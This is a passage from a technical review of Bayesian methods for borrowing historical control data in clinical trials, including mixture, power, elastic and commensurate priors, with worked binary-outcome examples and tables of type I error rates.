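| 0.112 | 1/64 | 16.5% | 5.7% | 80.2% |

The wide components keep the gain in power and avoid the near-certain false positive at a drift of 50, but no careful planner would borrow from a source that far away. The joint choice removes Lindley's paradox but doesn't protect against moderate drift. Within the range of drift that Ratta and colleagues consider plausible, the highest error rate hardly changes and is more than three times the nominal 5% in every borrowing design.

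The benefit is different for binary outcomes. A rate can't drift by more than 100 percentage points, so the type I error rate doesn't climb towards 100% in the same way. However, Ratta and colleagues found that, at equal borrowing strength, the maximum type I error rate was about 6% higher with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) component than with weaker components.

### Where to centre it

The near-100% error rate in the table comes from the vague component's location. A normal component that carries as much information as one patient pulls the estimate towards its centre, even after the historical component has lost all its weight. With 50 new controls, the pull is 1/51 of the distance to that centre, which is negligible for a small drift but almost one standard deviation at a drift of 50. The treated group has a vague prior of the same width, but with 150 patients its pull is only a third as large, so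 the two pulls don't cancel.

Weru and colleagues compared several locations for the vague component. In trials with a control arm, the type I error rate could rise to 100% when a normal component was centred on the historical mean, a common choice. Two alternatives kept the error rate bounded. The first centres the component on the mean of the new controls, but this makes the prior depend on the data it will be combined with, and it produced two-peaked posteriors more often. The second keeps the historical centre but replaces the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed t-distribution, whose influence fades as the drift grows. This prior can be fixed in advance, but it needs more computation and slightly raised the error rate under moderate drift.

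A third solution, recommended by Ratta and colleagues, is to make the vague component very wide, because the centre of a nearly flat curve hardly affects the estimate. Weru and colleagues advise against very wide components because of Lindley's paradox, which arises when *w* stays the same as the spread increases. The two papers therefore disagree less than their advice suggests, and both conclude that *w* means little until one knows which vague component goes with it.

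### Choosing w

In practice, planners often choose *w* by convention. *Getting started with RBesT (binary)*, the introduction to a widely used software package for these priors, recommends adding a vague component and gives it a weight of 20% in its example, so *w* is 0.8. Otherwise, planners ask experts how confident they are that the historical data are relevant and turn the answer into a number. Weru and colleagues also start from a judgement of how plausible it is that the data are relevant, then simulate what would happen if that judgement were wrong. They found that smaller values of *w* reduced both the gains and the losses.

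When *w* is uncertain, giving it a prior has no advantage over fixing it at the mean of that prior. Weru and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Neuenschwander and colleagues that both choices lead to the same inference about the control rate. This is because *w* enters the mixture formula linearly, so averaging over its possible values replaces it with its mean.

Ratta and colleagues propose asking clinicians about results instead of probabilities. Their procedure has four steps.

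1. Make the vague component extremely wide, with a standard deviation 1,000 times that of one patient's outcome.
2. Centre it on the historical mean, since the location no longer matters.
3. Ask clinicians what control result would leave them evenly split on whether the historical data are relevant. The distance from the historical mean to that result is the "equipoise drift".
4. Calculate the *w* that gives the historical component a posterior weight of exactly one half at that result.

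In their hypothetical trial, an equipoise drift of 0.3 standard deviations gives a *w* of about 0.0008. Someone who read that as a degree of confidence would conclude that the planners had almost no faith in the historical data, although the design borrows heavily when the historical and current data agree. The protocol should therefore state the equipoise drift as well as *w*.

The question is also useful with an ordinary vague component. In our example, with a *w* of 0.8 and a Beta(1, 1) vague component, the historical component has more than half of the posterior weight after 10 responses among 20 patients and less than half after 11. Choosing 0.8 therefore means trusting the historical rate of 25% until more than half of the new patients respond. Few clinicians would probably choose that threshold if asked directly. If they chose 8 of 20, *w* would have to be 0.41, and the estimate after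 11 responses would be 0.525 instead of 0.462. After 5 responses, the estimate would still be close to the historical rate, at 0.259.

*Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) addresses the same problem, that *w* can't be directly interpreted as the amount the analysis eventually borrows. It uses a posterior that explicitly mixes the result with full borrowing and the result with none, with a cap on the weight given to the full-borrowing result.

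### Self-adapting mixture priors

Another response is to let the new control data determine *w*. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAM*, argue that the weight should reflect how much the old and new data conflict, which nobody knows in advance. Their self-adapting mixture (SAM) prior requires the planner to specify δ, the smallest difference between old and new control rates that would make borrowing inappropriate. It then compares how well the new data fit the historical rate θ_h with how well they fit a rate that differs from it by δ:

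R = L(θ_h) / max{ L(θ_h + δ), L(θ_h − δ) }, and w = R/(1 + R)

This *R* is a likelihood ratio, unrelated to the ratio of standard deviations above. If we set δ to 20 percentage points in our example, 5 responses among 20 give an *R* of 5.5 and a *w* of 0.85. With 11 responses, *R* is 0.025 and *w* is 0.02. Ordinary updating then reduces the historical weight further, to less than 1%, and the estimate is 0.545, as if there were no historical data. SAM differs most from a fixed weight in the difficult middle range. After 9 responses, SAM gives an estimate of 0.437, compared with 0.328 for a fixed *w* of 0.8.

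Yang and Yuan (2026), in *SAMprior for Binary Endpoints*, simulate a spondylitis trial with 35 control and 70 treated patients. The historical response rate is 36% and δ is 20 percentage points. They set each method's threshold for success so that its type I error rate is about 5% when there is no drift. The last three columns show how often the simulated trials declared the drug better.

| True control rate | True rate on the drug | No borrowing | Fixed w of 0.5 | SAM |
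|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 36% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 61% | 6.5% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| 36% | 56% | 64.2% | 85.1% | 83.1% |
| 42% | 62% | 63.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| 16% | 36% | 71.8% | 54.5% | 66.2% |

When the control rate has drifted up to 60%, SAM removes more than half of the excess positive results that the fixed weight produces, and it loses only 2 points of power when there is no drift. Its rate of positive results with that drift is still 10.0%, well above the 6.5% without borrowing. When the control rate has fallen to 16%, a trial using SAM is also less likely to detect a useful drug than one without borrowing. These results come from SAM's developers and cover a single design, so they are a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size in other designs.

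Yang and colleagues describe SAM as calibration-free, but the planner still has to choose δ by judgement, and the result depends on that choice. With δ at 10 points instead of 20, even a perfect match of 5 responses among 20 gives a *w* of only 0.61, because the control arm is so small. The advantage is that a clinician may find δ easier to judge than *w*.

The more basic objection is that SAM uses the new control data twice, first to set the prior and then to update it. *From priors to performance* (2026) therefore classifies it as an empirical Bayes procedure, one that estimates part of the prior from the data being analyzed. A protocol can specify the rule and the value of δ in advance, but not the prior itself. The same is true of a related method, described in *WOW* (2025), that sets the weight according to how surprising the new data are under the historical prior. *Adaptively Combining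 Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) extends SAM to trials whose control patients fall into several distinct clusters.

SAM also leaves the choice of vague component to the analyst, and Ratta and colleagues note that their findings apply to SAM as well. After 11 responses in our example, replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(0.01, 0.01) raises SAM's final historical weight from 0.3% to 14%, with the same patients and δ.

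## Power priors and weights set by the observed disagreement

In a mixture prior, *w* is the probability that the whole historical prior applies. A power prior instead has a weight that states how much of the historical information to keep. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the historical likelihood to a power a0 between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ L(p | historical data)^a0 × p₀(p)

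Here p₀ is the initial prior we would use if we had no historical data. Setting a₀ to 0 leaves only p₀, and setting it to 1 gives full pooling.

### A fixed power

With 25 responders among 100 historical patients, the likelihood is proportional to p^25 × (1−p)^75. Raising it to the power a0 gives p^(25·a0) × (1−p)^(75·a0), which multiplies both counts by a0. If a0 is 0.25, the historical data count as 25 patients, of whom 6.25 responded. Combining these counts with an initial Beta(1, 1) prior gives a power prior of Beta(7.25, 19.75).

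If 5 of the 20 new control patients respond, the estimate is 12.25/47, or 0.261. If 11 respond, it is 18.25/47, or 0.388, compared with 0.545 if we ignore the historical data. The historical data count as 25 patients in both cases, because a fixed power doesn't depend on how much the new and historical data disagree.

The rule is easy to explain, but van Rosmalen and colleagues note that it is generally unclear how to choose a0. Some researchers avoid the question by not discounting at all. *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research* (Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 58 papers on the use of historical data, 8 of which pooled the historical data completely.

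A second difficulty is that a0 sets the share of historical patients borrowed, not the number. A quarter of 100 patients is 25, but a quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which would outweigh a control arm of 20 whatever its results. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about large historical sources in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, a review of 218 borrowing methods. The MAP prior limits borrowing because it models how much trials differ. The power prior assumes that the old and new rates are equal, then discounts the old data in case they aren't. For normal outcomes, though, each value of a0 corresponds to a value of τ.

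### Learning the power from the data

Ibrahim and Chen also proposed treating a0 as unknown. The analyst gives it a beta prior, π(a0), and lets the old and new data determine it together with the response rate:

prior(p, a0) ∝ L(p | historical data)^a0 × p₀(p) × π(a0)

The hope was that a0 would end up near 1 when the two sources agreed and near 0 when they didn't. But this version has a flaw caused by a constant that statisticians normally ignore.

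We can write the likelihood of the 100 historical results in two standard ways. We can use the probability of the particular sequence of responses and non-responses, p^25 × (1−p)^75, or the probability of 25 responders in any order, which is larger by a factor of C(100, 25), or about 2.4 × 10^23. When we estimate only *p*, the choice makes no difference because the factor cancels. When a0 is also unknown, the factor becomes C(100, 25)^a0, which grows with a0 and so favours larger values of a0.

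In our example, with a uniform prior on a0 and 5 responders among the 20 new patients, the posterior mean of a0 is 0.26 if we use the count and 0.017 if we use the sequence. The 100 historical patients are therefore worth about 26 patients or fewer than 2, although the count and the sequence give the same information about the response rate.

The second figure is so low because any particular sequence of 100 results is extremely improbable, even under the best-fitting rate. Raising a tiny number to a higher power makes it smaller, so the calculation favours an a0 near zero. Banbeta, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2019) report in *Modified power prior with multiple historical trials for binary endpoints* that the weight in this version tends to zero however well the old and new data agree.

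Ibrahim and Chen's own example has the same pattern. They analysed a trial of the HIV drug zidovudine in 183 patients and borrowed from an earlier trial with 823. A prior with a mean of 0.50 for a0 led to a posterior mean of 0.02, and a prior with a mean of 0.99 led to 0.53. The 95% interval for the treatment effect excluded zero only with the second prior. The low weights are weak evidence that the two trials disagreed, since the method tends to produce low weights anyway. Ibrahim and Chen advised against relying on a single prior for a0.

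Neuenschwander, Branson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, called this standard way of estimating a0 inappropriate and recommended a modified version or a different method. Duan and colleagues had proposed the modification in 2006. It divides the discounted likelihood by its own total over all possible rates:

prior(p, a0) = [ L(p)^a0 × p₀(p) / ∫ L(p)^a0 × p₀(p) dp ] × π(a0)

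In this version, called the normalised power prior, multiplying the likelihood by a constant *c* now puts c^a0 in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* that it also corrects another fault of the first version, in which the historical data alone changed the distribution of a0. With normalisation, a0 keeps the prior that the analyst chose until the new data arrive.

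### Why one earlier trial says little about a0

The normalised version updates the support for each value of a0 according to how probable the new result is under that value. In our example, the probability of 5 responders among 20 is 0.048 with a0 at 0, 0.152 with a0 at 0.25, and 0.185 with a0 at 1. A perfect match with the historical response rate therefore supports full pooling only 1.2 times as strongly as giving the historical data a quarter of their full weight. With a uniform prior on a0, its mean rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

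Conflict between the historical and current data also has only a mild effect. After 11 responders, the mean of a0 falls to 0.31 and the estimated rate is 0.406, close to the 0.388 we got by fixing a0 at 0.25.

Larger trials don't solve this. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) examined the best possible case, in which the old and new estimates are identical and the new trial is infinitely large. They proved that for a normally distributed estimate, a Beta(a, b) prior on a0 then becomes only Beta(a + ½, b). The mean of a uniform prior therefore rises from 0.5 to only 0.6. The result also holds approximately for binary outcomes.

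The normal case shows why. If the historical estimate has standard error σ₀ and the new one has standard error σ, then for a given a0 the new estimate should fall around the old one with variance σ² + σ₀²/a0. When the two estimates coincide, the probability density of the new estimate is proportional to one over the square root of that variance. As σ shrinks to zero, the density becomes proportional to the square root of a0. Full pooling (a0 = 1) is then √(1/0.25), or 2, times as well supported as an a0 of 0.25, even with unlimited new patients. Two trials give only one observed difference, and enrolling more patients makes it more precise but doesn't add a second.

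Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with two trials that compared the antibiotics fidaxomicin and vancomycin. The risk ratios were 1.16 and 1.17, but the posterior for a0 hardly differed from its uniform prior.

Lesaffre and colleagues found the same in simulations where the old and new controls came from the same population. The uncertainty about a0 did not materially decrease as the groups grew to 10,000 patients. Borrowing cut the variance of the treatment effect by about 13% in one simulated trial with 100 patients per group, and by about 7% in one with 1,000 per group. Full pooling would have cut it by 25%.

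These results appear to conflict with *ANPP* (2024), which states that the posterior for a0 has most of its mass around one when the data sets fully agree. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since with 5 responders in our example, the posterior density of a0 is highest at 1 but 44% of the probability lies below 0.5.

Disagreement can move a0 much further than agreement can. According to *ANPP*, any true difference between the sources drives the weight to zero as the samples grow. That includes differences too small to matter to a patient. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites simulations in which large data sets led to more discounting than the analysts wanted. At realistic sample sizes, the weight can move slowly. Pawel and colleagues calculate that even if the estimates differ by three historical standard errors and the new trial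 is infinitely large, the posterior for a0 has only a slight peak, at about 0.1.

Lesaffre and colleagues defend the refusal to pool by comparing it to a significance test, which can't prove that two populations are the same. Agreement between two samples is only some evidence that their true rates are similar. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't help the analyst decide how cautious to be. With one historical trial, that depends mostly on the prior for a0. Pawel and colleagues therefore suggest fixing a0 from outside knowledge, using a prior that favours high values, or estimating a0 by a different method.

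With several historical trials, each can have its own power, so the method can discount one unusual trial and keep the others, whereas a robust MAP prior keeps or discards the set as a whole. Banbeta and colleagues apply this method to the Dutch-Belgian leukaemia trials, where 86.3% and 81.9% of the historical controls went into complete remission, compared with 82.6% of the new controls. They also describe a version in which the powers come from a common distribution, so that trials expected to be similar get similar weights. In a small simulation by Lesaffre and colleagues, this version also failed to pool data that agreed.

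### Computing the weight from the observed difference

Several methods give up on a posterior for a0 and calculate a single weight from the difference between the old and new controls.

The empirical Bayes power prior, which Gravestock and Held proposed in 2017, sets a0 to the value that makes the new result most probable. With 5 responders, that value is 1, so the analysis pools all the historical data with the new data. With 9 it is 0.054, and with 11 it is 0.016, at which point the historical data count for fewer than 2 patients.

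This method reacts far more strongly to the observed disagreement than the normalised power prior and needs no prior for a0. Its weakness is that it treats the best-supported value of a0 as known. We saw that after 5 responders an a0 of 1 was only 1.2 times as well supported as 0.25, yet the empirical Bayes rule counts all 100 historical patients in full. Lesaffre and colleagues make the general objection that a single value probably understates the uncertainty about how much to borrow.

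Elastic priors let the planner decide in advance how the weight should fall. Jiang, Nie and Yuan (2020), in *Elastic Priors to Dynamically Borrow Information from Historical Data in Clinical Trials*, measure disagreement with a statistic *T*, such as a chi-square statistic, and convert it to a weight between 0 and 1:

g(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(a + b × log T))

The analysis then divides the variance of the historical prior by g(T). For a beta prior, this is approximately the same as multiplying both parameters by g(T), so *n* historical patients count as g(T) × *n*.

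The planners set *a* and *b* in four steps.

1. Clinicians name δ, the smallest difference that rules out borrowing, as they do for the SAM prior.
2. A computer simulates many new control groups with the historical rate and records *T* for each.
3. It does the same for rates that differ from the historical one by δ in either direction.
4. The planners choose a low value of *T*, typical of agreement, at which the weight should be about 0.99, and a higher one, typical of conflict, at which it should be about 0.01. These two conditions determine *a* and *b*.

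To choose the two values of *T*, Jiang and colleagues maximise power when the historical and current data agree, minus a penalty for type I error when they conflict. In their simulations, each percentage point of type I error counted as much as one point of power up to an error rate of 10%, and as much as three points above that. Because the penalty is explicit, it can be discussed with a regulator before the trial.

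For our example, we can skip the simulation and require a weight of 0.99 after 7 responders and 0.01 after 11. The formula then gives weights of 0.23 after 9 responders and 0.04 after 10.

Jiang and colleagues prove that as both samples grow without limit, an elastic prior borrows everything if the true rates are equal and nothing if they differ. When the true rates are equal, the normalised power prior does not borrow everything, even in this limit. In finite samples, however, Jiang and colleagues point out that different true rates can always produce similar observed rates, and the analysis then borrows when it shouldn't.

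Wang and colleagues list many other ways to calculate the weight, including the overlap between the two distributions and the p-value of an equivalence test, which checks whether the data demonstrate similarity. They warn that an unusual new sample can distort any such weight, because the sample may resemble a historical source that is unusual in the same way.

### Test-then-pool

The simplest function gives the historical data either full weight or none. In test-then-pool, the analyst tests whether the old and new control rates differ, pools the data if the difference is not significant, and discards the historical data if it is. Jiang and colleagues include an equivalent all-or-nothing rule as a special case of the elastic prior and report that it performs about as well as the smooth version.

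Suppose we use a normal test at the 5% level, which requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. With 9 responders among 20, the new rate is 45%, the pooled rate is 34/120, and the standard error of the difference is

√[ 0.283 × 0.717 × (1/100 + 1/20) ] = 0.110

The difference of 0.20 is 1.81 standard errors, so we pool, and the estimated control rate is 35/122, or 0.287. With one more responder, 10 in all, the difference of 0.25 is 2.25 standard errors, so we drop the history, and the estimate rises by 21 percentage points to 11/22, or 0.500.

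| Method | 5 of 20 respond | 9 respond | 10 respond | 11 respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the history | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| Fixed a0 of 0.25 | 0.261 | 0.346 | 0.367 | 0.388 |
| Normalised power prior | 0.258 | 0.335 | 0.366 | 0.406 |
| Empirical Bayes power prior | 0.254 | 0.414 | 0.471 | 0.525 |
| Elastic prior | 0.254 | 0.346 | 0.455 | 0.536 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.254 | 0.287 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

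In test-then-pool, the test's low power probably does more harm than the jump, which is the most visible defect. If the true rate has drifted 20 points, to 45% in the new trial, a control arm of 20 patients still passes the test 59% of the time, and the analysis then gives every historical patient full weight. With a drift of 10 points, it passes 88% of the time.

### When a worse result succeeds

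In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (Viele, 2026), the statistician Kert Viele raises a further objection to weights calculated from the observed difference. A trial could fail with one result and succeed with a slightly worse one, because the worse result may be closer to the historical data, and the extra weight those data then receive can more than make up for the smaller observed effect.

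In an invented example, a new trial of a drug borrows the treatment effect from an earlier trial. The earlier trial estimated the benefit at 3 points with a standard error of 1, and the new trial, which is much smaller, has a standard error of 10. The analysts pool the two estimates unless they differ at the 20% level, which here means by more than 12.9 points. The drug succeeds if its final estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero.

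- If the new trial finds a benefit of 15 points, the gap is 12 and we pool. The combined estimate is 3.1 with a standard error of 1.0, and the drug succeeds.
- If the new trial finds a benefit of 17 points, the gap is 14 and we drop the history. The estimate is 17 with a standard error of 10, or 1.7 standard errors, and the drug fails.

Testing for disagreement at the 5% level would prevent the reversal in this example, because the rule would then drop the history only for a new benefit above 22.7 points, which is large enough to succeed without the history. The reversal can occur when a rule starts to discount the history at differences smaller than the success criterion requires, whether the discount is smooth or abrupt.

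Viele writes that he has not seen this behaviour with other borrowing methods. For a binary outcome, it cannot happen if each arm has its own prior and the protocol fixes both before the trial. Replacing one non-responder with a responder multiplies the posterior for that arm's rate by p/(1−p), apart from rescaling. This factor increases with *p*, so it shifts probability towards higher rates, whatever the shape of the prior. A better result on the drug, or a worse one on the control, therefore cannot lower the probability that the drug is better.

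That covers a fixed power prior, a MAP prior and a robust mixture with a fixed *w*. It also covers the normalised power prior, because averaging over a0 leaves a prior for the rate that depends only on the historical data, as Ye and colleagues' formula shows. It does not cover empirical Bayes power priors, elastic priors, test-then-pool or the SAM prior, because they all use the new control data to build the prior.

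Fixing the prior in advance is therefore the most complete answer to the objection. A fixed a0 is the simplest way, and Viele notes that reviewers of medical devices often prefer static weights. Some proposals keep a data-dependent weight but limit it. Wang and colleagues mention one by Feißt and colleagues that puts an upper bound on a0 to control the type I error rate, and three others that combine a maximum weight with a measure of agreement. A cap limits how much the weight can change, but it doesn't guarantee that a better result always does at least as well as a worse one.

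For a small trial with a binary outcome, planners can check every possible result. Two arms of 20 patients each have only 21 × 21, or 441, possible results, so a computer can apply the rule to all of them and list every case in which one more responder on the drug, or one fewer on the control, turns a success into a failure.

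## Commensurate priors and controls that change over time

A commensurate prior gives each trial its own control rate, whereas a power prior assumes that the trials share one. It centres the new trial's rate on the old trial's and uses another parameter, which the analyst usually estimates, to set how much the two may differ.

Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues (2011), in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information*, developed commensurate priors because borrowing can raise the type I error rate when old and new data conflict. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, adapted them to a wider range of regression models and presented them as an extension of Pocock's 1976 proposal. Pocock's method required researchers to specify the typical drift themselves, whereas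 a commensurate prior uses the data to help estimate it.

### Centring the new rate on the old one

For a binary outcome, let θ_h be the log-odds of response among the historical controls and θ_c the log-odds among the new ones. The commensurate prior is

θ_c | θ_h ~ N(θ_h, v)

Here *v* is the allowed variance, and its square root is the allowed standard deviation. (In Pocock's formula, *v* was the variance of one patient's outcome.) A small *v* keeps the new rate close to the old one, and a large *v* barely constrains it. Papers on commensurate priors usually use the precision, 1/*v*, and many call it τ, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* does. A larger τ then means more borrowing, whereas in a MAP prior it means less.

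We can apply this to the invented trial, in which 25 of 100 historical patients and 11 of 20 new control patients responded. We use a normal approximation on the log-odds scale to keep the arithmetic short.

1. The historical log-odds are ln(25/75), or −1.10, with a sampling variance s² of 1/25 + 1/75, or 0.053.
2. The new log-odds are ln(11/9), or 0.20, with a sampling variance of 1/11 + 1/9, or 0.202.
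3. The prior for θ_c has a mean of −1.10 and a variance of s² + v, because the old rate is itself uncertain. With an allowed standard deviation of 0.5, *v* is 0.25 and the prior variance is 0.303.
4. The estimate is the average of −1.10 and 0.20, each weighted by one over its variance. The weights are 3.30 and 4.95, so the average is −0.32, which is a rate of 0.42.

| Allowed standard deviation | 95% range for the new rate if the old rate is 25% | Estimated rate after 9 of 20 respond | Estimated rate after 11 of 20 respond |
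|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% to 29% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 11% to 47% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4% to 70% | 0.41 | 0.50 |

If 5 of the 20 respond, the estimate is 0.25 whatever the allowed standard deviation, which then affects only the precision.

### Converting between a0, v and τ

With a normal likelihood and a fixed *v*, this is a power prior in another notation. Raising the historical likelihood to the power a0 divides its information by 1/a0, so the prior variance becomes s²/a0. The commensurate prior has variance s² + v. Setting the two equal gives

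a0 = s² / (s² + v)

For the three rows of the table, a0 is 0.84, 0.18 and 0.05. The 100 historical patients therefore count as 84, 18 and 5.

A hierarchical model with one historical trial belongs to the same family. There, the difference between the two trials has variance 2τ², which replaces *v*:

a0 = s² / (s² + 2τ²)

Chen and Ibrahim (2006) prove in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* that the two methods give the same posterior with this a0 if the common mean has a flat prior. The τ of 0.35 from the eight ankylosing spondylitis trials gives a 2τ² of 0.245, almost exactly the value in the middle row of the table.

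The conversion also helps with large historical sources, which can dominate the analysis when a0 is fixed. If the old trial had 10,000 patients instead of 100 and the allowed standard deviation stayed at 0.5, they would count as only 21 patients, because a0 shrinks along with s² as the trial grows. A planner who prefers power priors can therefore choose a plausible *v* first and calculate a0 from it.

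Chen and Ibrahim also cover several historical trials. If there are *J* of them, all the same size, their formula simplifies to a weight for each of

a0 = s² / (s² + (J + 1)τ²)

As the number of historical trials (*J*) rises, each trial's weight falls, but the total borrowed still increases. With τ at 0.35, one trial of 100 patients counts as 18 patients, and eight such trials together count as 37.

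When τ is unknown, Chen and Ibrahim suggest estimating it with a hierarchical model and averaging the formula over τ's posterior to get a "guide value" for a0. For the two zidovudine trials in Ibrahim and Chen's earlier paper, the guide value was 0.415. With that weight, the estimated treatment effect on the log-odds scale was −0.344, and its 95% interval, from −0.724 to 0.043, just included zero. The hierarchical model gave an estimate of −0.336.

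The agreement confirms the algebra but does not show that 0.415 is the right weight. The posterior standard deviations of the between-trial variances were at least four times their means, so two trials provided little information about those variances. The prior for them must have strongly influenced the guide value.

### Estimating how far the new rate may stray

The methods are no longer interchangeable once the analyst estimates these parameters, because a prior that looks neutral for one parameter is not neutral for another. For example, a uniform prior on a0 has a median of 0.5. By the conversion, *v* equals s² at that value, so the median allowed standard deviation equals the historical standard error, which is 0.23 for 100 historical patients but 0.023 for 10,000. A uniform prior on a0 therefore expresses a stronger belief that the old and new rates agree when the old trial is larger.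 A prior placed directly on *v* does not have this side effect.

The evidence about the parameter can also differ. A MAP prior can use the spread among several historical trials, but a commensurate prior with one historical source can use only the difference between that source and the new controls.

In the invented trial, a perfect match of 5 responders among 20 supports an allowed standard deviation of 0.1 only twice as strongly as one of 1. With 11 responders, the data support 1 almost six times as strongly as 0.1. A single earlier trial provides too little information to determine *v*, just as it does for a0, so the prior for *v* matters a great deal.

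#### The spike and the slab

A common choice is a spike-and-slab prior. It puts a lump of probability (the spike) on one very small allowed variance, at which the old and new rates are practically the same, and spreads the rest (the slab) over larger variances. The data then shift probability between near-complete pooling and very weak borrowing.

As a simplified example, suppose the allowed standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.071, the spike, or 1, a single value that stands in for the slab.

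| Responders among 20 | Probability of the spike afterwards | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

After 11 responders, the estimate is close to the 0.462 from the robust mixture with a *w* of 0.8, because both priors combine a component that gives the historical data a lot of weight with one that gives them very little. Both priors also share a defect, Lindley's paradox. If we replace the slab's value of 1 with 100, the spike still has 88% of the probability after 11 responders, and the estimate falls to 0.34.

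The range between the spike and the slab needs as much thought as the slab's upper end. Van Rosmalen and colleagues tested a commensurate prior that Murray and colleagues had designed for survival data. Its spike was at a standard deviation of 0.071 on the log-hazard scale, which means a typical difference of about 7% in the hazard. Its slab went from 0.71, where hazards typically differ by a factor of two, to 100. The prior gave no probability to standard deviations between 0.071 and 0.71.

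In their simulations, the true differences between trials fell in that gap. With between-trial standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the type I error rates were 8.6%, 14.4% and 17.2%, compared with 4.0% to 4.8% without borrowing. When the trials did not differ, the rate with borrowing was 4.4%. Van Rosmalen and colleagues say the method borrows too much and suspect that its published settings are not the best. The missing middle range is a likely reason, because a method that allows only for a 7% difference or a twofold one will often favor 7%.

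The documentation of *glm.commensurate*, a function for fitting these priors, describes a version of the spike and slab that doesn't completely rule out any value of the precision. It uses two half-normal distributions on the precision. The planner still decides how much probability the middle range gets.

A high probability on the spike doesn't always mean heavy borrowing. In the Dutch-Belgian leukaemia data, Murray's method put all the probability for the baseline hazard on the spike. Yet its estimated hazard ratio for the treatment was 1.107, close to the 1.118 from the new trial alone and far from the 0.941 from pooling. Murray's was the only method in the comparison that let the shape of the hazard curve differ between trials, which gives a model more ways to treat the old and new data differently. To judge the degree of borrowing, an analyst should therefore compare the final estimate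 with the results of pooling and of no borrowing instead of relying on one parameter.

#### Fixing the prior for v, or choosing v from the data

Hobbs and colleagues propose both fully Bayesian and empirical Bayes versions of the commensurate prior. In the fully Bayesian version, the protocol specifies a prior for *v*, which fixes the prior for the new control rate in advance. If the drug arm has its own fixed prior, a better result on the drug can't turn a success into a failure.

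An empirical version instead picks *v* from the data. The simplest form uses the value that makes the observed difference most probable, which is the squared difference minus the two sampling variances, or zero if that is negative. After 5 responders among 20, *v* is zero and the analysis fully pools the historical and new controls. After 11, the allowed standard deviation is 1.2 and the estimate is 0.51. The prior depends partly on the new controls' data, as it does under SAM or an elastic prior, so planners need to check for the same reversals.

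### A trend in one direction

Like Pocock's method, the commensurate prior assumes that drift is equally likely in either direction. Estimating *v* does not help when care steadily improves, because *v* describes only the size of the drift.

Van Rosmalen and colleagues simulated a trend in which the hazard of death fell by 5% from each trial to the next. The type I error rate of Murray's method rose to 13.8%. When they added the trial's number to the model as a variable, so that the analysis could estimate the trend, the error rate fell to 6.2%. But power also fell, from 92.4% to 72.2%, barely above the 69.0% achieved without borrowing. Much of the apparent gain in power had come from the bias in the new drug's favour. Because there were only a few trials from which to estimate the trend, correcting for it used up most of the information from the historical controls.

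### Earlier controls in a platform trial

Platform trials are better suited to estimating a trend. In these trials, several drugs enter and leave under one protocol and share a control arm. When a drug enters late, some control patients have already been through the trial. These patients are nonconcurrent controls, which resemble historical controls but come from the same protocol.

According to *Ganitumab and metformin plus standard neoadjuvant therapy in stage 2/3 breast cancer*, the breast-cancer platform trial I-SPY 2 compared its first five experimental regimens only with controls randomised at the same time. In September 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval to a combination containing pertuzumab for high-risk tumours with high levels of the protein HER2. The trial's control treatment for these patients did not include pertuzumab, so the investigators and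 the monitoring board required the trial to drop that control treatment. I-SPY 2's standard analysis now adjusts for time trends, which lets it use controls enrolled at any time since the trial opened.

#### Linking the periods in a chain

*The Bayesian Time Machine* (Saville, Berry and colleagues, 2022) sets out a general method for this problem. The method divides the trial into equal time intervals and models responses in neighbouring intervals as more similar than those in distant ones.

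*Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* uses a simple chain of this kind, adapted from the REMAP-CAP trial. Let *T* be the most recent period. For each arm,

log-odds in period t = log-odds in period T + θ_t, with θ_T = 0 and θ_t ~ N(θ_{t+1}, v)

Each link between adjacent periods is a commensurate prior that centres one period's time effect on the next period's. The same structure suits any ordered series in which adjacent members are similar, such as successive AI models.

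The allowed variance accumulates along the chain, reaching k × v for a period *k* steps back, so old data lose influence gradually, without a cut-off date. With an allowed standard deviation of 0.1 per step and a response rate of 25%, 100 control patients from one period back, taken alone, count as 84. They count as 52 if they come from five periods back, and as 35 from ten.

A long chain also makes *v* easier to estimate, because ten periods give nine successive differences in the control arm alone, while two trials give only one.

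#### Why overlapping arms reveal the trend

In the stroke model, the time effect θ_t is the same for every arm, so data from patients on other drugs can help adjust the earlier controls for changes over time. Berry Consultants, the statistical consultancy where Saville was a director, traces the idea to comparisons of athletes from different eras, which rely on overlapping careers.

Suppose drug A and the control run through both halves of a platform trial, while drug B enters in the second half. In the first half, 25% of control patients and 40% of drug A patients respond. In the second half, 50% of drug A patients respond. Drug A has not changed, so the 10-point rise in its response rate is an estimate of the trend. Adding those 10 points to the first-half control rate gives a predicted second-half control rate of 35%, which the analyst can combine with the response rate observed in the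 controls who enrolled alongside drug B.

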